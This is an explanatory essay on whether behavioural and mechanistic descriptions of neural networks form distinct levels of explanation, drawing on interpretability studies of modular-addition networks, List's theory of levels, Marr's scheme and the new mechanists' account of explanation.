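# Whether behavioural and mechanistic descriptions of AI systems form distinct levels of explanation

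## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

AI models are commonly described in two ways: by their behaviour, meaning which outputs follow which inputs, and by their mechanism, meaning the internal parts and steps that turn an input into an output. Philosophers of science have long argued about similar pairs, such as mind and brain, software and hardware, or an economy and the people in it, and both they and scientists often describe these pairs in terms of "higher" and "lower" levels. Whether behaviour and mechanism are levels in any such sense is partly a question about explanation in general and partly a question about neural networks, the kind of system behind nearly all current AI.

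A small example shows the difficulty. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours, it ends at 1, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 59, and many of the networks reached perfect accuracy. The ones they studied most closely placed the 59 numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues argued that these networks then used different procedures. Some used a "Clock" procedure, which treats each number as an angle, adds the two angles and reads off the sum. Others used a "Pizza" procedure, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. The Pizza procedure works because pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On an ordinary clock face,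 6 + 7 and 12 + 1 both come to 1, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is directly across the centre from the midpoint of 12 and 1.

Researchers dispute how different these procedures are. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, count them as two low-level versions of one abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined networks that Zhong's group had published, found the same disc-shaped arrangement in both kinds of network, and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

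Even if they are right, the puzzle remains, because it requires only that two procedures could give the same answers. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, gives a cleaner example by comparing a table that stores a separate answer for every pair of numbers with a single rule that covers all pairs. For addition modulo 59, the table needs 3,481 entries. The table and the rule can give identical answers with identical confidence. But changing one entry in the table can leave the other 3,480 as they were, while changing the rule alters many answers at once.

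Suppose someone asks why a network that adds modulo 12 answered "1" to "10 plus 3". One reply is that it adds correctly. Another describes the network's procedure, with the circle and the angles. Both replies may be explanations, or correct addition may be just the fact that the procedure explains. "It adds correctly" seems to explain something, since it also covers what the network would have answered if the second number had been 4. But it may only restate the network's answers in a general form.

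### What is inside a network

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the neurons produce, and they change with the input. Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to psychological states in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France would be in the weights and a currently active judgment would be in the activations.

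Features are harder to define. Some early researchers hoped to read a network neuron by neuron, but single neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of thing. Many researchers now look for features as directions in the space of activations, which are patterns spread across many neurons. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, concede that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word is also ambiguous. It can mean the pattern inside the network or the thing outside that the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content.

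A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out a piece of computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a clause. It consists of attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between positions in a text.

Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the network. In an ablation, they disable a part, typically by setting its output to zero, and see what goes wrong. In activation patching, they overwrite some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

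*PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, describes an experiment with three runs. In the first, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the activations. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the experimenter repeats the Colosseum sentence but swaps in one activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two sentences.

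Neither technique fully explains what a part does. Hu and colleagues stress that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a removed part.

### The two descriptions

A behavioural description gives a system's outputs, or its output probabilities, across inputs and settings, but not what happens inside the system. "This network gives the right sum for all 3,481 pairs" is a behavioural description. For many leading language models, outsiders can produce only behavioural descriptions, because the companies don't release the weights.

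A mechanistic description identifies internal parts and their roles, and shows how their organised interaction produces the behaviour. A report about internals, which include the weights, the activations and anything computed from them, does not necessarily do this. For example, a complete printout of the adding network's weights would not be a mechanistic description, because it would not pick out any parts or give them roles.

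Williams and colleagues use a definition from philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. In a network, that phenomenon is usually a behaviour, so anyone describing the mechanism needs at least a rough behavioural description to begin with.

### Levels of description, explanation and reality

"Level" has at least three meanings here, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

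A level of description is a vocabulary and the set of possibilities one can tell apart in it. List (2019), in *Levels*, models the simplest case as sorting possibilities into groups and ignoring the differences within each group. If a description of the adding networks records only each network's final answer, all perfect adders fall into one group. A finer description that also records the score a network assigns to each possible answer splits that group. Zhong and colleagues found that the score for the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were in their typical Pizza network, and much less so in their typical Clock network. Both descriptions are behavioural, so whether two networks "behave the same" depends on how finely one describes their behaviour.

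Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, observe that dropping decimal places from a measurement is enough to create a new level of description, though nobody learns anything from it. The terms of a level of explanation must explain something. Robertson and Wilson identify such levels by how answers to a question relate to each other. "Lightning" and "a discarded match" are competing answers to the question of why a bushfire started, since very likely only one of them is true. "Lightning" and "climate change has made extreme weather more common" do not compete, and someone who knows both understands the fire better. On this approach, "it adds correctly" belongs to its own level of explanation only if it answers some question about the network and complements the account of the procedure.

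An ontological level is a level of reality. A levelled ontology, as List calls it, is the view that the world itself has levels and that the levels in our descriptions correspond to them. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim suspected that talk of levels might prove to be "only a figure of speech", but thought it worth trying to make sense of it first.

Levels can be related by supervenience. One set of facts *supervenes* on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. A network's behaviour supervenes on its weights, wiring and settings together, because two copies that match in all three must give the same output probabilities for the same input. The weights do not supervene on the behaviour, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same.

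Kim proposed to call one level higher than another if the first supervenes on the second but the second does not supervene on the first. By that definition, a network's behaviour is higher than its weights. But whether the network's answer to "10 plus 3" is odd also supervenes on the weights and not the reverse, and few people would treat that fact as a level of its own. Supervenience alone therefore cannot show that behaviour is a level of explanation, let alone a layer of the world.

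*Multiple realisability* is the possibility that different lower-level states give rise to the same higher-level state. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, using networks trained to add modulo 31 under different rules for updating the weights. Every rule that led to the sudden, delayed generalisation under study gave the same circle-based algorithm. But the algorithm occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer under a standard rule, and about 254 under a modified one. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.8% and 97.6% respectively, so the behaviour was close but not identical. Multiple realisation can occur between algorithm and circuit, as it does here, or between behaviour and algorithm, as in Lžičař's pair of table and rule, where two algorithms produce the same behaviour.

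### Marr's cash register

The neuroscientist David Marr set out the best-known scheme of levels for information-processing systems in 1982. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why it solves that problem. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI.

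Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. As Ku and colleagues retell it, the register adds because addition meets shoppers' expectations, such as that the total should not depend on the order in which the items reach the till. At the algorithmic level, a register might store prices as decimal digits and carry from right to left, or it might first convert them to binary. At the implementation level, it might use toothed wheels or a chip. An engineer can replace the hardware without changing the algorithm, or use a different algorithm that still gives the correct totals.

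Marr's levels fit neural networks less neatly than they fit cash registers. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, although the neurons are numbers in a program and the physical parts are chips. Chalmers treats circuits as algorithmic processes. A mechanistic description may therefore belong to Marr's algorithmic level, his implementation level or both, depending on who classifies it. The place of behaviour is also unsettled. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, equates behaviour with the computational level, but a record of outputs leaves out the "why" that Marr includes in his definition of that level.

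### Three questions that people run together

"Do behavioural and mechanistic descriptions form distinct levels?" can mean any of three things.

The question of whether there are two levels in reality is about the network itself. Its capacity to add may be a fact at a level of its own, or there may be only one level of facts, which people describe in more or less detail.

Whether there are two kinds of explanation depends on whether "it adds correctly" ever answers a "why" question that the account of circles and angles does not answer, or answers less well.

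Perhaps "behavioural" and "mechanistic" descriptions differ only in how we get evidence about the same system, by watching its outputs or by examining its internals.

Someone may hold that there are two kinds of explanation but only one layer of reality, because which explanation is useful depends on who is asking and what for. Robertson and Wilson allow for this position and note the danger of inferring levels in the world from levels in a scientific practice. The two kinds of evidence also do not correspond one-to-one with the two kinds of explanation. Zhong's group inferred the Pizza procedure partly from the pattern of output scores, which is behavioural evidence for a mechanistic claim. In a patching experiment, the researcher changes something inside the model and observes the effect on its output. For this reason, Williams and colleagues consider the split between behavioural and mechanistic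 approaches misleading at best.

Four positions on these questions have serious defenders:

- Levels are real: the world itself has layers, and a system's behaviour and its mechanism can belong to different ones.
- Behaviour is what mechanisms explain: a behavioural description states the fact, and a mechanistic description explains it.
- Higher-level explanation stands on its own: some explanations hold good without the details of the mechanism, and may even be better for leaving them out.
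- Levels talk misleads: science offers many explanations for many purposes, and ranking them as higher and lower distorts how they relate.

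## The view that levels are part of reality

People who think of the world as layered often picture small things at the bottom and the larger things they make up above them. The philosophers Oppenheim and Putnam gave the classic version of this picture in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), which lists six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. In their scheme, everything above the bottom level must break down completely into things from the next level down, and nothing may have a part from a higher level.

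Oppenheim and Putnam hoped that science could one day explain each level by the level below. A theory of the parts "micro-reduces" a theory of the wholes if it explains every observation that the other theory explains and is at least as well organised. They thought it far-fetched to explain a psychological regularity directly from subatomic physics, but neurons might explain psychology, biochemistry might explain neurons, and atomic physics might explain biochemistry. They saw promise in a forerunner of today's artificial neural networks, a net of idealised neurons, each either firing or silent, designed by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They thought such nets could give hypothetical explanations of memory and of how we recognise shapes.

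They also noticed that such an explanation is easy to fake. If we call an atom "Tran" when it belongs to a transparent substance, we can say that water is transparent because all its atoms are Tran, but this explains nothing. To prevent this, they tied each level to a list of the terms that scientists already use for it. Explanations of networks can be faked in the same way. If "addition neuron" only means a neuron in a network that adds, the term does not help explain addition.

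Kim doubted that composition was the right basis for levels. A slab of marble consists of smaller pieces of marble, but it would be odd to put the slab on a higher level than the pieces. Other things seem to belong to two levels at once, such as List's example of a computer, which has both physical and computational properties. Angela Potochnik and Brian McGill objected that wholes often have parts from several levels. Much of the human body, for instance, is fluid outside its cells.

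Kim also imagined an android with a mind, a case Miller (2024) discusses in *Looking for Levels*. The android belongs with living organisms because of what it can do, but a full account of it would contain no biology. Miller replies that the android's mind has no bearing on the level of its physical properties. That seems right, but it means sorting properties into levels instead of whole things.

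Kim also objects that reductionists have little use for levels. If physics explained all of chemistry, and chemistry explained all of biology, then physics would explain all of biology, and the levels in between would be unnecessary. If so, Oppenheim and Putnam's levels would matter only while science was incomplete.

Composition can put a neural network on a higher level than its neurons, but it cannot put the network's behaviour and its mechanism on different levels, because the network that adds correctly is the same object as the network that arranges numbers around a circle.

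### Levels of facts

List sorts facts, rather than things, into levels. In this framework, a "world" at a given level is a complete specification of the facts at that level. For a flask of water, a world at the molecular level gives the state of every molecule, while a world at a higher level gives only facts about the water as a whole, such as its temperature. The higher-level world leaves out molecular facts but is still complete at its own level, because it includes every fact about the water as a whole.

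Each level therefore has its own set of possible worlds, Ω for the lower level and Ω′ for the higher level. A supervenience mapping, σ, takes each world in Ω to the one world in Ω′ that it gives rise to. List requires the mapping to be surjective, so every higher-level world arises from at least one lower-level world. Often it arises from many, as with temperature, which makes it multiply realisable. But List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, treats multiple realisability as optional, since one set of facts can supervene on another even if they match one to one.

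A system of levels is a collection of levels together with a collection of supervenience mappings that meet three conditions:

- S1: If one mapping leads from level L to level L′, and another from L′ to L″, the collection also contains the mapping that applies the first and then the second.
- S2: Each level has a mapping to itself that changes nothing.
- S3: From any level to any level there is at most one mapping.

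By S1, if a network's output scores supervene on its weights, and its final answers supervene on those scores, then its answers supervene on its weights. S2 is a formality. S3 reflects the idea that lower-level facts determine higher-level ones in only one way.

Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019), in *Extending List's Levels*, would relax S3. Suppose political scientists have a score for how much each voter likes each option and want to work out which options each voter approves of. They can count every score above some threshold as approval, but several thresholds may do equally well, and each gives a different mapping from scores to approvals. The same problem arises for an AI content filter that scores each message from 0 to 1. An operator can block everything above 0.5 or only messages above 0.9. Under S3, these two mappings from scores to decisions cannot both link the same pair of levels.

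Dewar and colleagues also want to allow mappings that give some lower-level worlds no higher-level counterpart. In their example, the chemistry of Venus's atmosphere determines no biological facts of any interest. Similarly, a melted chip has a physical state but computes no function. They would also drop the requirement that mappings be surjective, so that a higher-level theory can describe possibilities that nothing at the lower level gives rise to. These changes make the framework more flexible but keep its basic idea.

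The definition leaves open what levels are, and List offers several possibilities. In the simplest, a level is a way of sorting possibilities into groups, which List calls a level of grain. The mapping takes each small group to the larger group that contains it, so a higher-level world is just a group of lower-level ones. The ontological reading is broader, because a higher-level world may be something that each member of such a group gives rise to, rather than the group itself. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures show the difference. Each determines the other, so both sort the states of a body of water into the same groups. They are therefore one level of grain, but List's broader definition allows them to be two distinct levels that supervene on each other.

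Another way to define a level starts from a language. List requires a language to have only sentences, a way to negate them, and a rule for which sets of sentences are consistent. A world is a consistent set of sentences that is as large as it can be, so it contains either each sentence in the language or its negation. Take a language whose only basic sentences are "the network answers 1 to 10 plus 3" and "the network answers 4 to 2 plus 2". It has four worlds, because each sentence can be true or false. Anyone who takes these sentences at face value must accept that there is a fact about which of the four worlds is actual. In this sense, List calls a language a "marker" of an ontology.

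### Why there is no single ladder

Oppenheim and Putnam rank their six levels in a single order from lowest to highest. List requires only a partial order, so some pairs of levels may have no ranking. For example, biology and geology both supervene on physics, but neither supervenes on the other, so neither is higher.

A running network's answers and its electricity use are a similar pair, since both supervene on the physical state of the machine. But two machines can give the same answers while using different amounts of electricity, and two runs can use the same amount and give different answers. It would make no sense to ask whether the answers are on a higher level than the electricity use.

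Kim had already suggested that a full system of levels would look more like a tree than a ladder. List goes further and allows that there may be no bottom level, with every level resting on a lower one.

### From weights to function

List's framework applies directly to neural networks, though List does not discuss them. For example, a small network might have one input, three hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces the product with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The output is the sum of the three neurons' contributions.

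Suppose three neurons have incoming weights of 1, 2 and 5, and outgoing weights of 4, 3 and 1. For an input of 1, their contributions are 4, 6 and 5, and the output is 15. Reordering the neurons, with each keeping both of its weights, changes only the order in which the contributions are added, so the output stays the same for every input. Three different neurons can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so at least six weight settings compute the same function. There are others, since doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the function unchanged.

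The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of neurons. Sager and colleagues trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and 256 neurons can be ordered in 256! ways, a number with 507 digits.

In List's terms, Ω is the set of all weight settings for a given wiring, Ω′ is the set of functions that those settings can compute, and σ takes each setting to its function. Different settings can compute the same function, so σ is many-to-one and the function is multiply realisable. On a real computer, the reordered networks may not compute exactly the same function, because the order in which a machine adds numbers can affect rounding. A behavioural description that records every decimal place might then distinguish some of them.

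A network's input-output function therefore meets the formal conditions for a higher level. These conditions are easy to meet, since even the oddness of a single answer satisfies them.

### What behaviour in use depends on

People usually mean more by a model's behaviour than its input-output function. For any text a language model receives, its weights determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's behaviour in use also depends on the prompt, which may include a company's instructions that the user never sees.

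A model's behaviour also depends on sampling. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, two runs with the same weights and the same activations up to that point can still print different words, because a separate step draws the word. Behaviour depends on tools too, so two copies of a model that look up tomorrow's weather on different days will probably give different answers. The effects of a model's outputs depend on its surroundings. A command to delete a file removes the file on one machine but only produces an error message on another where the model lacks permission.

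If internals include activations, then over a whole run they reflect some of this, because each drawn word and each search result becomes part of the next input. But if the model's last act is the command to delete the file, its internals can be the same whether the command works or fails.

"The model deleted the file" therefore does not supervene on the model's internals. It supervenes on the lower level only if the worlds at that level also include the prompt, the random draws, the replies from tools and the state of the machine. List calls it relativised supervenience when one level supervenes on another only relative to some further parameter. Behaviour in use supervenes on weights in this way, relative to a fixed setting. Without a fixed setting, neither behaviour nor internals supervenes on the other, much as neither biology nor geology supervenes on the other, but both supervene on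 a larger body of facts about the model and its surroundings.

### Supervenience without reduction

Even where a model's weights determine its behaviour, it may not be possible to state the behavioural facts in the language of weights. List argues that such translation fails in general.

In this argument, a higher-level sentence reduces to a lower-level one if the lower-level sentence is true in exactly the lower-level worlds that make the higher-level sentence true. These worlds form the higher-level sentence's inverse image under σ. For example, the inverse image of "the water is at 20 degrees" is the set of all molecular states that make it true. Given supervenience, the inverse image always exists, but the lower-level language may have no sentence that describes it.

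List's reason is based on counting. A set with 3 members has 2³ = 8 subsets, and a set with n members has 2ⁿ. An infinite set has uncountably many subsets, which means that even an endless numbered list would leave some out. The sentences of any ordinary language are countable, so they do fit on such a list. If there are infinitely many lower-level worlds, then almost all sets of those worlds have no sentence that describes them. List says it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if the languages of different sciences matched so well that every higher-level sentence had a lower-level translation.

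Dewar and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as an endless row of switches. The lower-level language has a sentence for each switch, and the higher-level language has a single basic sentence, which is true only if every switch is on. The switches determine whether that sentence is true, but no lower-level sentence can mean that all of them are on, because every such sentence is finite and leaves out some switches. A lower-level sentence that is true when every switch is on therefore stays true if a switch it leaves out is turned off.

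The switch example proves that supervenience can hold without reduction. The counting argument, which is meant to show that this is the normal case, is less convincing. Higher-level languages are countable too, so only countably many sets need a lower-level description, and scientists do not choose those sets at random. List accepts that a lower-level language could describe all of these sets, but regards this as a very special case.

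Dewar and colleagues also worked out conditions under which the higher level does reduce to the lower one. Suppose that both languages are first-order and agree wherever their vocabularies overlap, and that some joint theory, written in both vocabularies, is true of exactly the possible combinations of lower-level and higher-level facts. Beth's theorem then implies that each higher-level term has an explicit definition in lower-level terms. List replies that assuming such a theory for psychology and physics comes close to assuming explicit laws linking the two, which scientists often cannot supply. Dewar and colleagues had conceded that the assumption is fairly strong, but they did not think it amounted to assuming reduction outright.

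The dispute matters well beyond List's framework. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience without Reducibility*, observes that standard versions of non-reductive physicalism hold that the mental supervenes on the physical but does not reduce to it, so they require that supervenience be possible without reducibility. Much also depends on what counts as a definition. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* distinguishes finite definitions from infinitary ones. If infinitely long sentences are allowed, "switch 1 is on, and switch 2 is on", continued for ever, counts as a definition.

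### Whether the argument applies to digital networks

Digital networks do not satisfy the argument's first assumption, that there are infinitely many lower-level worlds. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network's weights have only finitely many possible settings. At 16 bits per weight, the network with three hidden neurons and six weights has 2⁹⁶. A language model also has finitely many possible inputs, because it reads a limited number of tokens at a time from a fixed vocabulary.

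Any definite claim about such a model's output probabilities is therefore true of a finite set of weight settings. A language that can describe each setting can describe the whole set by joining those descriptions with "or". So the counting argument gives no reason to think that behaviour is irreducible to weights in principle.

A higher-level description may still be irreducible in practice, since List notes that even an available translation may be too long to use. The number of possible settings for a model with a billion 16-bit weights has nearly five billion digits. Jerry Fodor's defence of the "special sciences", such as psychology and economics, raised the further question of whether a list on that scale could explain anything.

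Sometimes there is a much shorter translation. If the language of weights includes arithmetic, "the network adds correctly modulo 59" becomes "for each of the 3,481 pairs, calculating with these weights gives the right sum the highest score". This is not the "Tran" trick, because it introduces no special term for weights that produce addition. The same method doesn't work for "the model writes polite letters", because nobody can specify exactly which strings of text count as polite. But the difficulty there is in relating the word "polite" to the outputs, which would be just as hard for someone who had never heard of weights.

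The counting argument may still apply to related cases. A model that uses tools and has no limit on how long it runs has infinitely many possible histories. A chip considered as a physical object may also have infinitely many possible states if its voltages vary continuously.

### Chance at one level, determinism at another

Levels can also differ in whether their histories are deterministic. List calls a history deterministic if, at every point, what has happened so far allows only one continuation. List's example is a diagram that shows a set of deterministic histories as paths. List then lays a grid over the diagram and treats all the states in one cell as a single higher-level state. Some paths pass through different points of the same cells before entering different cells. At the higher level, these histories share a beginning and then diverge, so they are not deterministic.

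Language models commonly sample the next token using a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose results look random but follow from a starting number called the seed. Suppose the model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% prints "yes" whenever the generator produces a number below 0.7. If the computer repeats its calculations exactly, the same prompt and seed always lead to the same word, but in a description that leaves out the seed, the same prompt can lead to either word.

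Conversely, a system can be random at a lower level and deterministic at a higher one. For example, a model might choose at random between writing "1" and writing "one", so that its text varies but the number it gives is always the same. List therefore thinks the question of whether a system is deterministic may have no answer until someone specifies a level.

If levels are levels of grain, the higher-level chance is only ignorance of the seed, because the description leaves out information that would have determined the outcome. But if each level has its own worlds, the higher-level world is complete and contains no seed to be ignorant of. List takes the second view and uses it to defend free will, arguing that several actions can be open to a person at the level of agency even if physics allows only one outcome. Both views use the same mapping and predict the same frequencies of "yes" and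 "no", so we cannot use the formalism or the data to decide between them.

### From a useful vocabulary to a real level

Levels of description are easy to construct, as Robertson and Wilson's example of the dropped decimal places showed, and so are sets of worlds to match them. Call a network "zog" if its first weight is positive and it answers 4 to 2 plus 2. The language of zog has two worlds, and there is a valid mapping from the weights to those worlds. Whether a given network is zog is a matter of fact, but few people would conclude that reality has a zog level.

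To rule out such cases, List appeals to science. Scientists find it useful, and even indispensable, to describe the world at different levels. List argues that it would be "a kind of 'miracle'" if this worked so well and nothing in reality corresponded to it. Here List adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. List also does not accept that Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more than is necessary, counts against levels. William Wimsatt had earlier replied that it depends on what one counts as necessary, and that our world might need an ontology as rich as a tropical rain forest.

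The philosopher John Heil accepts that the terms of everyday life and the special sciences may be irreducible, and that levels of description may be useful. But he doesn't take this as evidence that reality itself has levels, because he thinks it is a mistake to infer the structure of the world from the structure of our descriptions.

A network's outputs are a hard case for List's side because everyone agrees they are real. Someone who believes in a single layer of reality can accept that a network printed "1" and add that computing a certain function is only a matter of having weights within a certain set. List's framework allows the function to be something over and above that set, but neither the conditions S1 to S3 nor the six orderings of three neurons give any reason to believe that it is. The reason would have to come from the science of neural networks, if its best explanations turned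 out to require behavioural terms. If those terms only state the facts that a mechanism explains, the appeal to miracles gives little support to a separate level of behaviour.

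## The view that behaviour is what a mechanism explains

On this view, a behavioural description is only a statement of what needs explaining, and the mechanistic description is the explanation, so the two are not explanations at different levels. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, defend a view of this kind. They object to an older account, which held that to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature. They argue that biologists and neuroscientists seldom have such laws and mostly explain things by showing how they work.

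*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change, from a starting condition to a finishing one. When a nerve cell signals to its neighbour, for example, it releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors and change the neighbour's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Machamer and colleagues represent a mechanism as A → B → C, where each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap, even if C always follows A.

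They made these claims only about neurobiology and molecular biology, but the adding network fits the pattern. It takes two numbers, turns them into points on a circle, and combines the points to produce an answer. A table of all 3,481 answers shows the inputs and outputs but not the steps between them.

The behaviour also determines what counts as part of the mechanism. Craver (2015) gives the example of a pool player, whose hair and arm muscles are both parts of the player, although only the muscles are parts of the mechanism behind a shot. Similarly, if a network can both add and multiply, a neuron that matters only for multiplication is not part of the mechanism for addition.

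### Craver's three questions

Craver thinks that "level" has many legitimate uses and that people get confused when they carry conclusions from one use to another. Craver distinguishes the uses by asking what kinds of things the levels order, what relation makes one thing higher than another, and what puts two things on the same level.

| Use of "level" | What it orders | What makes one item higher | What puts two items on the same level |
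|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Objects | Being larger | Being of similar size |
| Oppenheim and Putnam | Kinds of thing | Being made up of the lower kind | Belonging to the same one of six kinds |
| List | Sets of facts | Supervening on the lower set | Belonging to the same set |
| Marr | Descriptions of one system | Being realised by what the lower one describes | Answering the same kind of question |
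| Mechanisms | What a whole does and what its parts do | Having the lower activity as a working part | No general answer |

The last row is Craver's own account. Let S be a whole that does something, ψ, and X a part that does something, φ. X's φ-ing is at a lower level than S's ψ-ing if and only if X's φ-ing is a component of S's ψ-ing, meaning that it takes place within S's ψ-ing and contributes to it. Craver's main example is a rat learning its way through a maze. One component of that learning is the mapping of the maze by the hippocampus, a brain region. A component of the mapping is the strengthening of connections between cells, and a component of the strengthening is the opening of certain receptors. That makes four levels, but only within this mechanism. It makes no sense to ask whether the rat's hippocampus is at a higher level than the filters in its kidneys, because neither is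 a part of the other.

Even within one mechanism, "same level" means very little. Suppose a mechanism has two main parts, an engine and a pump, and the pump contains a valve. The engine and the pump are not on different levels, because neither is part of the other. The same is true of the engine and the valve. Yet the valve is on a lower level than the pump. Craver accepts this result and concludes that being on the same level has no significance for mechanisms.

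These levels do not separate behavioural descriptions from mechanistic ones. The network's adding is at a higher level than the contribution of any one neuron. But it is not at a higher level than the organised activity of all the network's working parts, because that activity is not a part of the adding. Craver calls the relation between the adding and this organised activity realisation. In the same way, the beating of a heart consists in the coordinated movements of its chambers. A full mechanistic description therefore covers at least two levels, the whole and its parts, while a behavioural description covers only the whole.

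Craver also denies that a mechanism and its parts can cause each other's activity. David Lewis pointed out that saying a whole sentence does not cause you to say its first half, because saying the first half is part of saying the whole. This matters when researchers say a circuit "causes" a model's behaviour. If the behaviour is the final output, such as the answer "1", they may well be right, because the circuit acts before the output appears. If the behaviour is the whole process of adding, from reading the numbers to giving the answer, the circuit's activity is part of that process and not a cause of it.

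### Describing without explaining

Mechanists call a model "phenomenal" if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and whatever modifies them, but not its internal causal structure. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, compare such models to the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it makes people sleep. Craver and David Kaplan hold that an explanation of how something works must go beyond a phenomenal model by revealing some details of the mechanism. They do not require all the details, or hold that more details always make a better explanation.

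But whether a description explains something depends on the question. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure p, volume V, amount n and absolute temperature T, with R a constant. At fixed pressure and amount, heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin (27 to 57 °C) increases its volume by 10%. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. Siegel and Craver agree that the gas law helps to explain why it popped, because the law shows what difference the heating made. This is an *etiological* explanation, which traces an event to its earlier causes. If someone asks instead why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates that fact mathematically. Answering that question requires a *constitutive* explanation, in terms of the molecules that make up the gas.

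The same distinction helps with the puzzle about "10 plus 3". If someone asks why the network answered "1" and not "2", we can reply that it adds correctly modulo 12 and that the second number was 3. If the second number had been 4, the answer would have been 2. This reply uses a behavioural regularity to explain a single output, as the gas law helps explain the popped balloon. But if someone asks why the network gives correct sums at all, "because it adds correctly" only restates what they want explained, as an appeal to a dormitive virtue does.

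Linguists face a similar question when they use language models to study people. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply the mechanists' standards and conclude that current models can show how a language could be learned, but not how people actually learn one. To show that, a model would have to predict what people say, and the steps inside it would also have to correspond to steps in the brain.

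### Whether other models explain too

The philosophers James Woodward and Michael Rescorla think mechanists are too quick to dismiss models that don't describe mechanisms. Their view, interventionism, is that a model explains an outcome if it correctly describes how the outcome would have differed had something else been different. Rescorla's example is Bayesian models of perception, which treat seeing as a kind of statistical estimate. In these models, the visual system combines the light that reaches the eye with prior expectations, such as that light usually comes from above, to estimate an object's likely shape. The models predict how someone's perception would change with different light or different expectations, without including any neurons. Rescorla calls them "highly non-mechanistic" and regards them as good explanations.

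Siegel and Craver reply that mechanists can agree. A Bayesian model may explain why someone saw a bump rather than a dent, but not why the visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising expectations in the light of evidence. They similarly treat Woodward's example, a network model that recalls a whole memory from a fragment. If the model captures how the brain organises recall, it describes a mechanism with many details left out, but if it only matches the brain's inputs and outputs, it does not explain how recall works.

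This reply defends the mechanists' view by narrowing it to the claim that a behavioural regularity cannot explain itself, which few people would deny. Such regularities can still explain individual outputs. An explanation of a regularity also doesn't have to describe a mechanism. Siegel and Craver allow that evolution can explain why kidneys regulate the blood as they do. Similarly, we can explain why a network adds correctly by saying that training adjusted its weights whenever it gave wrong sums. This explains the behaviour without merely redescribing it or describing the network's parts.

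### Sketches of mechanisms

Psychologists often explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities, without saying which parts of the brain have them. Philosophers call this functional analysis, and many have thought it independent of mechanistic explanation. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out, and that filling in the missing structure turns the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation. In a blog post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychology and neuroscience describe aspects of the same mechanisms, so psychological explanation is not autonomous.

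The Clock procedure from the adding networks is a functional analysis in this sense. It goes beyond describing behaviour, since the Pizza procedure can give the same answers, but it doesn't specify which neurons do what.

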